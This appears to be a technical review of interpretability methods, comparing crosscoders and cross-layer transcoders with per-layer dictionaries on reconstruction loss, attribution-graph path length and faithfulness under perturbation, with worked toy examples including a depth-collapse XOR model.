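With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss than the 18 per-layer SAEs. If the total is 18,000, for example, each SAE gets 1,000 features, and a concept that stays in the residual stream through all 18 layers takes up one feature in every SAE. The crosscoder can represent that concept with a single feature and use the other 17 for other concepts.

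With the same training compute, the SAEs reached a lower loss than the crosscoder. Every crosscoder feature has weights for all 18 layers, so training a crosscoder with 18,000 features takes about as much compute as training 18 SAEs with 18,000 features each. At large budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

The loss in these comparisons is the squared error plus the sparsity penalty, so a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean a lower reconstruction error. Lindsey and colleagues also compared the error with the number of features active across the whole model, adding up the L0 of all 18 SAEs. On this measure, they report a "dramatic benefit" for the crosscoder. This is partly because a persistent concept counts 18 times for the SAEs and once for the crosscoder, but counting this way makes sense for someone who has to read all the active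 features.

The weakly causal crosscoder (WCC), which researchers use for circuits, captures less with the same number of features. Lindsey and colleagues found that a WCC needed a dictionary three to four times as large to match the acausal crosscoder. Its features can read only one layer, so they can't combine weak signals from several layers or reconstruct anything earlier than the layer they read. The WCC did, however, use compute slightly more efficiently than the acausal crosscoder, though slightly less efficiently than the SAEs.

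None of these results is directly comparable to the 50% agreement of the CLT's full replacement model. Crosscoder features always read the activations of the original model, which still does all the computation. An error at layer 3 therefore doesn't affect what the features read at layer 15, and errors don't compound.

### No matched test of the two methods

No published test appears to compare a CLT with a crosscoder on the same model under matched conditions. Anthropic's two main studies both used an 18-layer model, possibly the same one, but Lindsey and colleagues compared crosscoders with SAEs, while Ameisen and colleagues compared CLTs with PLTs and neurons.

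McDougall and colleagues came closest to comparing the two methods directly. They trained both weakly causal crosscoders (WCCs) and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with overlapping sizes (about 256,000 or 512,000 features) and target L0s (50 or 150). But each WCC reconstructs the residual stream at four layers, while each CLT predicts the MLP outputs of every layer. They compared the CLTs with per-layer transcoders and didn't report a comparison with the WCCs.

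A fair comparison of errors would need a common target. DifFRACT did this for single layers by training SAEs to reconstruct an MLP's output from that same output, and transcoders to predict it from the MLP's input. The transcoders did about as well or slightly better at the same L0 in all six settings, even though the SAEs were given the output they had to reconstruct. For features that span layers, researchers could train a WCC and a CLT on the MLP outputs of the same model, with equal numbers of features and equal L0. The WCC would have the easier task, so a small advantage wouldn't mean much. If the CLT matched it, there would be little reason to think that crosscoders capture more of what the MLPs do.

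## Do features that span layers make a graph simpler?

On the telephone prompt, the CLT graph had a much higher replacement score than the PLT graph, probably in large part because its paths were shorter. Shorter graphs are the main practical reason for letting a feature span layers. The graphs are shorter because duplicate features are merged, and these duplicates arise in two ways.

The first is cross-layer superposition. Lindsey and colleagues expect it when a model has more layers than a computation has steps, because one step can then be spread over several layers. Suppose the MLPs of layers 5 and 6 both respond to "Dallas", and each writes half of the vector for "Texas". Per-layer transcoders need one feature for each half, while a single CLT feature can write both. Merging the two features removes a node but doesn't shorten any path, because neither feature activates the other.

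The second is persistence, where a concept stays in the residual stream after some layer has written it. Lindsey and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical model in which features 1 and 2 are present at five successive layers. The MLPs of the third and fourth layers combine them into feature 3, which is still present at the fifth. Separate SAEs for each layer need 13 features, five for each of the first two concepts and three for the last. The graph connecting them has 14 arrows, ten of which only show that a concept was still present one layer later. An ideal crosscoder needs three features and two arrows, from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 3.

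Real dictionaries contain such duplicates too. McDougall and colleagues first tried to initialise their multi-layer dictionaries for Gemma 3 by joining features from single-layer SAEs, but this picked features at different layers that represented roughly the same concept. They then chose features starting from the earliest layers, and after each choice they excluded the later features whose encoder vectors best matched the chosen feature's decoder vector.

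*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) trained one SAE on the activations of every layer, treating each layer's activation vector as a separate example. Over a large sample of tokens, a feature was likely to be active at several layers, especially in larger models. This is limited evidence that features persist across layers, because a feature could be active only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 8 on another.

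Researchers could also train separate SAEs and group the duplicates afterwards. Lindsey and colleagues expect this to be difficult, partly because SAE training is random. A crosscoder does the grouping during training.

### Why the same concept keeps coming back

A concept that persists across layers doesn't by itself create duplicate features in a PLT graph. Transcoders predict MLP outputs, so if later MLPs don't change the concept, their transcoders have nothing about it to predict. PLT graphs still contain long chains of near-identical features, and the growth of the residual stream helps explain why.

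In many models, the norm (length) of the residual stream vector grows exponentially from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues found this in their 18-layer model, and earlier work found it in the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. Because the model rescales the stream before each component reads it, a vector that keeps its original length makes up less and less of what later layers read. One conjecture is that this growth helps the model make room for new information, because it can outweigh old information by writing the new at a larger scale instead of cancelling the old with its exact negative.

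But the model then has to keep amplifying information to preserve it. Suppose the norm grows by 5% per layer. After 15 layers the stream is about twice as long, so a "Copenhagen" vector v that an early layer wrote once has about half its original strength after rescaling. To keep it at full strength, each later layer must add 5% of its current length. If the MLPs do this, each needs its own PLT feature that reads "Copenhagen" and writes a little more of it. One CLT feature at the first layer can replace all of these features by writing v to the first MLP's output, 0.05v to the second, 0.0525v to the third, and so on.

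### Shorter paths in CLT graphs

Ameisen and colleagues measure a graph's simplicity by its average path length, which is the average number of edges on a path from the prompt's tokens to the output, weighted by each path's influence. If half the influence travels along paths with two edges and half along paths with four, the average is three.

They report an average path length of 2.3 for a CLT with 10 million features and 3.7 for PLTs with the same total number of features. Influence therefore passes through an average of 1.3 features between a token and the output in the CLT graph, and 2.7 in the PLT graph. Both figures are for a single prompt, an analogy about capital cities, so they aren't averages for the model. The researchers also compared path lengths across a set of ordinary text prompts, and they call shorter paths one of the most important advantages of CLTs.

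The measure may understate the difference, because it only counts influence that traces back to tokens, and long paths lose more of that influence to error nodes than short paths do.

For example, the PLT graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contains a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each helping to activate the next. In the CLT graph, features at layer 1 replace the whole chain, so a reader no longer has to recognise seven nodes as the same concept and group them by hand.

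Collapsing the chain also makes it less likely to break. If a dictionary lacks one of the seven features, the researcher can't trace the signal any further back. If each feature independently has a 90% chance of being in the dictionary, the whole chain is intact only 0.9⁷ ≈ 48% of the time. But merging can also hide steps that the model really takes.

McDougall and colleagues found a similar advantage for CLTs in Gemma 3. They ranked the features in each graph by influence and counted how many it took to reach a given share of the total. On the prompt "The National Data Authority (N", given to the instruction-tuned 1B model, it took fewer features to reach any given share in the CLT graph than in the transcoder graph. They say that CLT graphs generally had fewer nodes and edges, but the published curves cover only this prompt.

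The joint review by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others has the broadest comparison, plotting replacement score against the number of active features for GPT-2. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) generally did better than per-layer transcoders (PLTs), even with the same number of parameters. But at the sparsity levels that matter for reading graphs, the PLTs were "not dramatically worse". So the size of the benefit probably depends on the model and the prompt.

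A linear path from each MLP's input to its output might merge layers with less compute than a CLT. If a PLT feature writes "Copenhagen" at layer 1, the linear paths at later layers can amplify it, so the feature in effect has decoders at those layers too. The evidence is mixed. In McDougall and colleagues' example, linear paths concentrated the influence in fewer features for both kinds of transcoder. In the joint review, adding linear paths to PLTs gave no significant advantage on GPT-2 and some advantage on a small Llama model, though a smaller one than CLTs gave.

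Even with a CLT, pruned graphs often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. One reason is that merging features across layers doesn't merge those that split a concept by context. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". Each "say during" feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and features became more specific as the CLT grew. A larger CLT can therefore explain more of the model but also give the reader more nodes to group.

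### How crosscoder features change between layers

The published evidence on crosscoders is more about the features themselves than the size of finished graphs. Lindsey and colleagues wrote in 2024 that weakly and strictly causal crosscoders had both helped to simplify their graphs, but they left those results for a later update. They did publish an analysis of the features in their acausal crosscoder.

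In a random sample of 50 features, some had decoder lengths that dropped suddenly on either side of their peak, which suggests that those features are confined to a few layers. Many others had decoder lengths that dropped gradually and were still substantial at most or even all layers.

A feature could build up gradually across layers because of cross-layer superposition, with several layers each contributing a part, or because one layer wrote the whole feature and the next amplified it. The two would look much the same, and Lindsey and colleagues say that telling them apart would ideally take circuit analysis.

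The directions of the decoder vectors also drift, some much more than others. The researchers show features of three kinds:

- some keep a fairly stable direction for as long as they are strong;
- some change direction over about the same number of layers as it takes their strength to fade;
- some stay strong throughout the model while their direction changes rapidly.

Small changes between neighbouring layers can add up. If a feature's direction kept turning the same way by 10 degrees at each layer, its vectors at neighbouring layers would have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but after nine layers its vector would be perpendicular to the original. A dictionary that gave each feature a single direction would have to split this feature into several.

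Drift also shows that "persistence" can be misleading. The residual connection passes a vector on unchanged, so if its direction changes, some attention layer or MLP must have written to the stream. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model isn't simply relaying these features. But some of the drift could arise because a decoder vector fits whatever is usually in the stream when the feature is active, which may include related concepts that later layers add.

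### How many layers does a crosscoder feature use?

*fmxcoders* argues that most crosscoder features aren't really cross-layer. The study trained standard crosscoders on eight neighbouring middle layers in each of four models, with 16,384 features and an average of 64 active per token. It then compared two ways of counting the layers a feature uses.

Norm coherence is the sum of a feature's decoder lengths over all layers, divided by the largest of them. It is 1 if the feature writes to one layer and 8 if it writes equally to all eight. Functional coherence measures which layers the feature's activation depends on. For feature i, the study sets layer ℓ to zero at the crosscoder's input and records the average relative change in the activation, S_i^ℓ. Then

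c_i = Σ_ℓ S_i^ℓ / max_ℓ S_i^ℓ

Suppose removing one layer changes a feature's activation by 80%, removing either of two others changes it by 40%, and removing any of the remaining five has no effect. The feature's functional coherence is then (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4)/0.8 = 2.

On Pythia-410M, the standard crosscoder's features had an average norm coherence above 7 but a functional coherence of only about 2. According to *fmxcoders*, this gap arises because the weights for different layers are independent parameters and the reconstruction loss does not penalise a feature for relying on one layer.

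The remedy has a part for each. The first is to factorise the weights. The weight that connects activation coordinate j at layer ℓ to feature i becomes

E_(j,i,ℓ) = Tr(A_j B_i C_ℓ)

where A_j, B_i and C_ℓ are small matrices belonging to the coordinate, the feature and the layer, and Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. All features share the layer matrices, and a feature uses the same B_i at every layer, so training can no longer adjust its weights at one layer in isolation. The decoder has the same structure. The study chose the sizes of these matrices so that the total number of parameters matched the standard crosscoder.

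The second part is masking, which gives each layer a 5% chance of being hidden from the encoder on any token during training. The crosscoder must still reconstruct all eight layers. At least one layer is hidden on about a third of tokens. A feature that reads only a hidden layer can't fire, but one that reads several layers may still fire.

Neither part raised functional coherence by itself. Together they doubled it to about 4 on Pythia-410M. The study also tested how well the best single feature could separate the classes in each of six text classification tasks. These are the average F1 scores, where 100 is perfect:

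| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Factorised, no masking | Factorised, 5% masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma2-2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The whole improvement comes from factorisation. The unmasked version scored highest on every model, although on Pythia-410M its functional coherence was no higher than the standard crosscoder's. Adding masking, which does make features depend on more layers, lowered scores by 5 to 9 points. These results are good evidence for sharing weights between layers, but they don't show that features become more useful when they depend on more layers.

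*fmxcoders* also reports that features with high functional coherence tend to represent concepts. In a factorised and masked crosscoder for Gemma2-2B, a feature for US states and cities scored 6.9 and one for supernatural beings scored 6.7, while a feature for digits scored 1.0. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, classed 1,195 to 3,319 features per model as semantic in the factorised and masked crosscoders, compared with 128 to 405 in the standard ones. The two designs differ in both factorisation and masking, so masking may not be the cause. Each design was also trained only once per model, and the judge isn't always reliable, according to the paper.

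Low functional coherence may not affect a graph's size much. Suppose "Texas" stays in the residual stream unchanged for eight layers. An encoder can detect it at any of them, and the decoders can reconstruct it at all eight. This feature has a functional coherence of 1, but it still replaces eight SAE features with one node, as in the ideal crosscoder with three features.

The finding does more to challenge the idea that crosscoders combine partial signals from several layers. But the study used the residual stream, which already adds those signals together. If two MLPs each write half of the signal for "Texas", the stream after the second contains all of it, and the encoder can read it from that layer alone. Training on the separate MLP outputs would be a better test of cross-layer superposition, and *fmxcoders* lists MLP outputs among the sites it did not test.

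### When the encoder reads only one layer

All the crosscoders in *fmxcoders* have encoders that read all eight layers. The study does not test WCCs or CLTs, the two designs that researchers use for circuits.

The functional coherence score would be uninformative for those designs. Each feature reads only one layer, so hiding any other layer from its encoder changes nothing, and the score is always 1. Masking couldn't raise the score either, because hiding the only layer a feature reads leaves it with no input. Factorising the decoders would still be possible, and the F1 scores suggest it is worth trying.

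The WCC that Lindsey and colleagues trained, whose features each depend on one layer, needed a much larger dictionary to match their acausal crosscoder. This may seem surprising if standard crosscoder features mostly depend on one or two layers anyway. But much of the gap could come from the WCC features' inability to reconstruct earlier layers, and the two findings come from studies that used different models and ranges of layers.

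It is still unclear how much the later decoder vectors matter in a WCC or a CLT. Ameisen and colleagues found that some CLT features write mainly to one or a few layers, some write strongly all the way to the last layer, and most fall in between. Decoder lengths measure how much a feature writes, but later features may not use all of it. Researchers could check by removing a feature's decoder vectors one layer at a time and measuring the effect on the features that read from the residual stream afterwards.

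For CLTs, the path lengths already provide indirect evidence. If the later decoder vectors did nothing, a CLT would behave like a stack of PLTs, and the paths in its graphs should be about as long as those in PLT graphs. Comparing a WCC graph with one built from separate SAEs would provide the same kind of evidence for crosscoders.

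## Does a smaller reconstruction error make a graph more faithful?

A shorter graph is an improvement only if the original model takes the steps it contains. Reconstruction error doesn't measure this. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a CLT with zero error on its training data could still have learned a different function from the model's, and go wrong on other inputs. It could also compute the same function by different steps. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting. Many algorithms sort a list correctly, and the sorted list doesn't show which one ran. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) similarly argues that output matching, which it calls a behavioural criterion, can only distinguish mechanisms that behave differently.

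A transcoder can have clear features and a low reconstruction error but still compute its output by a different mechanism from the model's. Olah thinks the field underestimated this risk when it moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE describes what the activations contain, so a poor choice of features may make the model's computation hard to follow but won't misrepresent it.

Requiring a transcoder to match the output of every MLP, not just the model's final answer, is a safeguard against unfaithfulness. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to hold the same list in memory after each step would probably be using the same algorithm. The safeguard is weaker for a CLT, because its early-layer features can predict a late MLP's output without reading anything from the layers in between. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model in which CLTs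 skip steps this way.

### A perfect match with the wrong response

Olah's own example needs only one layer. The model to imitate takes the absolute value of each number in its input, which two ReLU neurons per number can do exactly:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

A transcoder trained on random inputs finds this solution easily. Olah then made one input, p, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, appear repeatedly in the training data. At 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a feature specifically for p, which adds

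p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

to the output. The original model has no such feature and treats p like any other input. But the correct solution needs three active features on p and the memorised one needs a single feature, so the sparsity penalty favours memorising.

Suppose λ = 1, b = 2 and no other feature fires. On p, the dot product p·x is 3, so the feature's activation is 1 and the output is exactly right. Now suppose λ is lowered to 0.7.

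| First three inputs | Original model | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.7, 1, 1 | 0.7, 1, 1 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 |

The transcoder has zero error on p, but it makes each output depend on all three inputs. Real language models memorise some text, so a feature like this in a CLT could be correct. The reconstruction error on that text would be low whether or not the feature was correct.

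### Perturbing both models

The table also suggests that we can detect the problem by making the same change in both models and comparing their responses. Ameisen and colleagues did this for their 18-layer model and its local replacement, with attention frozen in both.

They perturbed the models at one token position at a time by changing an earlier feature, adding a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, or adding a random direction. They consider the first method the most realistic, since the model may hardly use a random direction. At each later layer, they subtracted the unperturbed activations from the perturbed ones and compared the resulting changes in the two models.

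They compared the changes using cosine similarity, which depends only on direction, and normalised error, which also takes length into account. In the toy example, the original's output changes by (−0.3, 0, 0) and the transcoder's by (−0.3, −0.3, −0.3). The cosine similarity is 0.58. The squared difference is 0.18, twice the squared length of the original's change, so the normalised error is 2.

Ameisen and colleagues report a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised error of about 0.4 one layer after the perturbation. Their more detailed results for the largest CLT put the similarity between 0.6 and 0.8, depending on the layer and the kind of perturbation. If the changes had equal lengths and a cosine similarity of 0.8, the normalised error would be 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, which matches the reported error. So one layer after the perturbation, the replacement's response seems to be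 roughly the right size but about 37 degrees off in direction.

Agreement then gets worse with every layer. Agreement in direction declines gradually, but the errors in size can become what the researchers call "catastrophic". They suspect the frozen normalisation denominators are the cause, because these can't grow with the residual stream and so don't dampen a perturbation that lengthens it.

Larger dictionaries had lower reconstruction error but did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size. This is the most direct evidence on the question, and it suggests that a smaller error doesn't make a graph more faithful, though the comparison covers only one model. Larger dictionaries may do worse because they have room for more specialised features, some of which may resemble the memorised feature in Olah's example, but nobody seems to have checked this.

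Similarly, CLTs reconstructed the MLP outputs better than PLTs did, but the two had about the same cosine scores, and PLTs had the lower normalised error one layer after the perturbation. Over several layers, errors built up slightly faster in the largest PLT replacement. Ameisen and colleagues think the CLT may do better here because its shorter paths give errors fewer chances to compound.

Some of the agreement may also be automatic, because the residual connection carries a perturbation forward unchanged in both models and both use the same attention patterns. If the scores count this agreement, they overstate how well the features imitate the MLPs.

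### How a single MLP responds

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* examines the MLP in isolation by comparing its Jacobian with the transcoder's. An MLP's Jacobian lists how much a small change in each input would change each output, so the comparison is like running the perturbation test on one layer in every direction at once. For the per-layer transcoders of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was only about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement.

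Nearly all of that came from what the study calls neuron features, whose encoder and decoder vectors closely match those of a single neuron in the original MLP. Neuron features alone scored about as high as the whole transcoder, while the remaining features scored about 0.05. Many of the remaining features also depended on chance. In two dictionaries of a million features that differed only in their random starting weights, only about 22,000 features had a close match in the other dictionary. If two such dictionaries reconstruct the MLP equally well, reconstruction error can't show which one has the right features.

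However, a faithful transcoder may not score perfectly. Olah expects superposition to blur the Jacobian. If a feature is spread over ten neurons, those neurons also respond slightly to the other concepts they help represent, and a good transcoder should leave these side effects out. A score of 0.3 is still worrying, but it's unclear how high a faithful transcoder would score.

The study also found that in two open CLTs, one for Gemma 2 2B and one for Llama 3.2 1B, the more a feature used its decoders for later layers, the less it resembled any one neuron (correlations between −0.59 and −0.93). The study takes this as a preliminary sign that cross-layer connections don't match the model's computation. This is weak evidence, because a feature that correctly combined neurons from several layers also wouldn't resemble any one of them.

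A lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee outputs closer to the original model's, let alone the same steps for computing them. The study kept only the most active neurons in each MLP of Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear map to correct the result. This replacement had a much higher reconstruction error than the transcoders, but its output probabilities were closer to the original model's. Adding terms to the correction lowered the error without improving the outputs.

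For dictionaries of the same design, reducing the error usually makes the graph more faithful. In the joint review by Lindsey and colleagues, error and replacement score were highly correlated across the dictionaries for GPT-2 and a small Llama model. Linear skip paths were an exception. They lowered the error, but the replacement score was worse at any given error. A skip path also passes on errors from earlier layers. Its whole output counts towards reconstruction, while the replacement score counts only the part that comes from features and tokens.

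### Counting a feature's effect once

The acronym experiments had to avoid counting a CLT feature's effect twice. To see how large the error can get, suppose the first MLP writes a vector v, and each of the next two MLPs adds half of the v already in the residual stream. The stream then contains v, 1.5v and 2.25v after each successive layer. A CLT feature that captures this writes v, 0.5v and 0.75v at those layers.

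If a researcher turns on the feature by adding each decoder vector at its layer, the second MLP adds another 0.5v of its own, and the third MLP then amplifies the inflated total.

| Method | v after layer 1 | v after layer 2 | v after layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect the feature should have | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Add each decoder vector while the MLPs run | 1 | 2 | 3.75 |
| Constrained patching through layer 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
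| Constrained patching through layer 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

Ameisen and colleagues call their solution constrained patching. It fixes the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer so that the MLPs in that range can't react.

The last two rows contain the same numbers for different reasons. Patching through layer 3 sets all three values directly. Patching through layer 1 leaves the original MLPs to compute the values at layers 2 and 3, so a match at those layers would be evidence that the feature describes them correctly.

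The choice of the last patched layer therefore affects what an experiment can show. Too short a range leaves out part of what the feature writes, while too long a range overwrites the consequences the researchers want to observe. In the acronym example, the features for "Analytics" act mostly through "say" features in layer 13 and beyond. Ameisen and colleagues expected the "Analytics" features to have less effect on the answer once the range extended past those layers, because the "say" features could no longer respond.

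In an alternative method, iterative patching, the CLT recomputes the features inside the range. This includes the knock-on effects, but only as the replacement model predicts them, and errors build up as the features are repeatedly encoded and decoded. This makes iterative patching less suitable for checking a graph.

### Why direct edges pass the test

Constrained patching also makes direct edges almost certain to pass the test. Suppose a graph has a path from feature A in layer 1 to feature B in layer 4, then to feature C in layer 8 and on to the output. If researchers suppress A and hold the MLPs fixed through layer 3, the change can only reach B by the linear route that defines the edge, whatever the original MLPs would have done, so only the effects on C and the output test the graph.

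The best-known quantitative evidence for attribution graphs comes from a test by Ameisen and colleagues on 20 prompts. They switched off each feature in the graph, measured how much the activations of later features changed, and compared these changes with the influence that the graph assigned to each pair of features. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 if they are identical, was 0.72. Few pairs had a high influence and no effect, or a low influence and a large effect.

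That is fairly good evidence that graphs identify which features influence which others. But each patch covered the feature's own layer and the two after it, a choice the researchers call arbitrary, so effects on features just above the source were partly guaranteed. The correlation also uses absolute values, so it would be just as high if the graph had excitation and inhibition reversed. And the graph could rank effects correctly but get their sizes wrong, and the perturbation test found the largest errors in size.

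An experiment on addition only partly confirmed the predictions. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 36 + 59 with 95. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for the final digit 6, the answer became 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 and kept the tens digit. Reversing the features for the final digit 9 should then give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Both results support the claim that a separate path handles the last digit, but only the first supports the more detailed claim that the model adds the remaining digit to itself, and the researchers warn against reading much into it.

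The researchers also often had to push features to negative multiples of their original activation, because setting them to zero changed the output too little. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of the mechanisms. A strong push can show that a feature can affect the answer, but not how much it contributed at its normal strength.

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) ran a larger test on Gemma 2 2B without freezing attention. They grouped CLT features by concept, suppressed the groups for one US state and its cities, and amplified those for another. The model switched to the second state's capital in 72.8% of 2,450 pairs. Random features from the same layers produced the switch in 0.7% of pairs, and features chosen only for their influence produced it in 4.2%. The method did much worse on painters' first names,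 with a success rate of 18.9%.

The controls make this good evidence that CLT features carry specific information in the original model. However, the researchers amplified features to 20 times their original activation by default, and when that failed, they searched for better strengths, as they also did for the controls. They scored only the final answer, so a swap can succeed even if the features don't influence each other as the graph's edges suggest.

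### Training for behaviour instead of activations

If reconstruction error is the wrong target, an obvious response is to train on something else. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a few of their Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries "end to end", which means running the model with the reconstructions in place and adjusting the dictionary to preserve the model's predictions. With MSE for the reconstruction error and KL for the KL divergence, a measure of how far the output probabilities have moved, McDougall and colleagues minimised

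(MSE + αβ·KL) / (1 + β), with α = MSE/KL

α puts the two terms on the same scale, so β sets their relative weight. Training treats α as a constant. Setting β = 0 gives ordinary training. The evaluation doesn't include a perturbation test of the fine-tuned dictionaries.

Lindsey and colleagues tried the same idea on per-layer transcoders with skip paths for GPT-2, replacing all the MLPs at once. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, and the reconstruction error hardly changed (0.226 to 0.23). But the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705, so features and tokens accounted for slightly less of the graph. They didn't pursue the idea further, though they note that a different weighting might have worked better.

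End-to-end training could make a dictionary less faithful. Ameisen and colleagues rely partly on the requirement to match every layer to keep the replacement close to the original mechanism. If a dictionary were trained only to get the final output right, one layer's errors could cancel another's. Keeping the reconstruction term in the loss limits this, but how well is an open question.

*CLT-Forge* reports that optimising the replacement score directly was unstable and gave noisy results, so the library trains on reconstruction error as a proxy. Even a stable version might not make graphs much more faithful, because the score rises whenever influence moves from error nodes to features, whether or not those features match the original model's steps.

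Olah's proposal, Jacobian matching, is closer to what the perturbation test measures. It penalises the difference between the MLP's Jacobian J and the transcoder's. Computing both in full would be too expensive, so the training multiplies each by a random vector v and penalises

‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖²

On average over many random vectors, this is proportional to the full difference. In the absolute-value example, it removed the memorised feature, but the features for the first three numbers remained slightly distorted. Olah warns that a transcoder could achieve a misleading match by using features that have large weights but are barely active, and that superposition makes an exact match undesirable in real models. The published results cover only the toy problem.

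### What the test would mean for a crosscoder graph

A crosscoder graph has no substitute MLPs, so there is no second model to perturb. The equivalent test would compare the graph's predictions with the original model's behavior. Researchers would change one feature in the residual stream, let the original MLPs run, and use the crosscoder's encoders to measure how much each later feature changed.

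The predictions could be wrong because the crosscoder missed a feature or divided the residual stream into the wrong features, or because the gradients poorly predict the effect of a large change. Varying the size of the perturbation could help to separate feature errors from gradient errors. For the barely active neuron that computes ReLU(3 − 2.9), the gradient badly overstates the effect of removing the first input, but it correctly predicts the effect of lowering that input by 0.05. Errors that shrink along with the perturbation would therefore suggest a problem with the gradients, while errors that remain would suggest a problem with the features. A CLT can predict the wrong response even to tiny perturbations, because its gradients come from the CLT rather than the MLPs it replaces.

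Double counting would be an even worse problem here. If a concept v persists for three layers, a WCC feature writes v at each of them. Adding all three decoder vectors would then leave 3v in the residual stream, even if the MLPs did nothing. The researchers would have to add v once, at the first layer, and could then treat the later decoder vectors as predictions to check.

No systematic test of this kind seems to have been published. Kamath et al. and Gurnee et al. used interventions to test particular mechanisms, but they didn't measure an error rate for a graph's edges in general. Keeping the original MLPs removes one source of unfaithfulness, but without such a test it's hard to say whether the gradients and the choice of features introduce more unfaithfulness than this removes.

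## Can a cross-layer transcoder skip steps that the model takes?

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can skip steps that the model takes, at least in a toy model. Suppose a model computes B from A in one layer and C from B in a later one. An early CLT feature that detects A can write B to the first MLP's output and C to the second's. The reconstruction is then correct at both layers, but the attribution graph shows A leading directly to C and omits the step through B. Replacing a multi-step computation with a direct jump from early features to late outputs in this way is called depth collapse.

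The main evidence comes from *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, which Georg Lange and three co-authors posted in February 2026. They built a small model whose steps they knew, trained transcoders on it, and then looked for signs that transcoders for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B also skip steps.

Letting one feature write to several layers is harmless if two MLPs each add half of "Texas" independently, but misleading if the second MLP reads the first one's output and turns it into something else. The researchers suggest two ways to tell these cases apart. The first is to compare the directions of the vectors the two layers write. If they are nearly perpendicular, the first layer has produced a separate intermediate result. The second is to stop the second layer from reading what the first wrote and see whether the behaviour persists. The two tests can give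 different answers when a later MLP amplifies a concept by reading it and writing more of it, because the directions match but blocking the later MLP's access to the earlier output removes the amplified part.

### A model with two known steps

The toy model takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The researchers number the layers from 0. The first MLP has four neurons,

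e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

The model has no attention, and each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream. Here are one input for which the whole expression is true and one for which it is false:

| | True input | False input |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1, −1, 1, 1 |
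| e | 1 | 1 |
| f | 0 | 0 |
| g | 0 | 0 |
| h | 1 | 0 |
| i | ReLU(2 − 1) = 1 | ReLU(1 − 1) = 0 |

In the first column, both XORs are true, so two neurons fire in the first MLP and their sum is large enough to overcome the −1 in the second MLP. In the second column, c and d are equal, so only e fires and the sum is too small.

The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed both MLP outputs perfectly using eight layer-0 features, and no layer-1 feature fired on any input.

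Four of the eight features each match one of the four true inputs. On the true input in the table, one of them fires alone. Its first decoder vector writes e and h, and its second writes i. The other four features each detect a false XOR. On a false input, two or three features are active together. Some of the features for true inputs also fire, because the input partly matches their pattern, but the features for false XORs have negative decoder weights that cancel this output.

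A simplified version makes it easier to see why one layer is enough. The feature

ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3)

equals 1 on the true input in the table and 0 on the other fifteen. Three similar features cover the remaining true inputs, and the sum of all four equals i on every input. None of them reads e, f, g or h, so this is a lookup table for the answer.

The per-layer transcoder (PLT) also reconstructed both outputs perfectly, but it kept the second step. Its layer-1 encoder put weight only on e, f, g and h, and its layer-1 features fired only on true inputs. The architecture didn't force this, because the original inputs are still in the residual stream when the second MLP reads it. A PLT could have ignored the first MLP's output and put the lookup table in layer 1, but it couldn't have left layer 1 empty.

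The two accounts match on all 16 inputs but differ under interventions. Erasing e from the stream after the first MLP on the true input lowers i to ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0 in the original model. In the CLT's version, i stays at 1 because the feature that writes it has already fired.

So training can find the shortcut, but it is less clear from this example whether the sparsity penalty caused it to. The CLT and PLT that the researchers analysed both had about two active features per input, so the shortcut didn't reduce the number of active features. Copying the model's own five neurons would need only 1.25 active features per input on average, because each of the two XORs switches on one neuron for half the inputs and the last neuron fires for a quarter of them. (This assumes that the decoders have biases, which can absorb the rescaling that the researchers applied to the outputs.) A sparser and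 fully faithful CLT may therefore have existed that training didn't find.

### Why another decoder costs so little

The argument that the sparsity penalty causes a CLT to skip steps is that extra decoder vectors increase the penalty only slightly. The penalty is the tanh of the vectors' joint length (the length of the single vector formed by concatenating them), multiplied by a constant c and the feature's activation inside the tanh. When c times the activation is 1, a feature with four decoder vectors of length 1 has a penalty of tanh(2) = 0.964, and a joint length of 4 would raise it only to 0.999.

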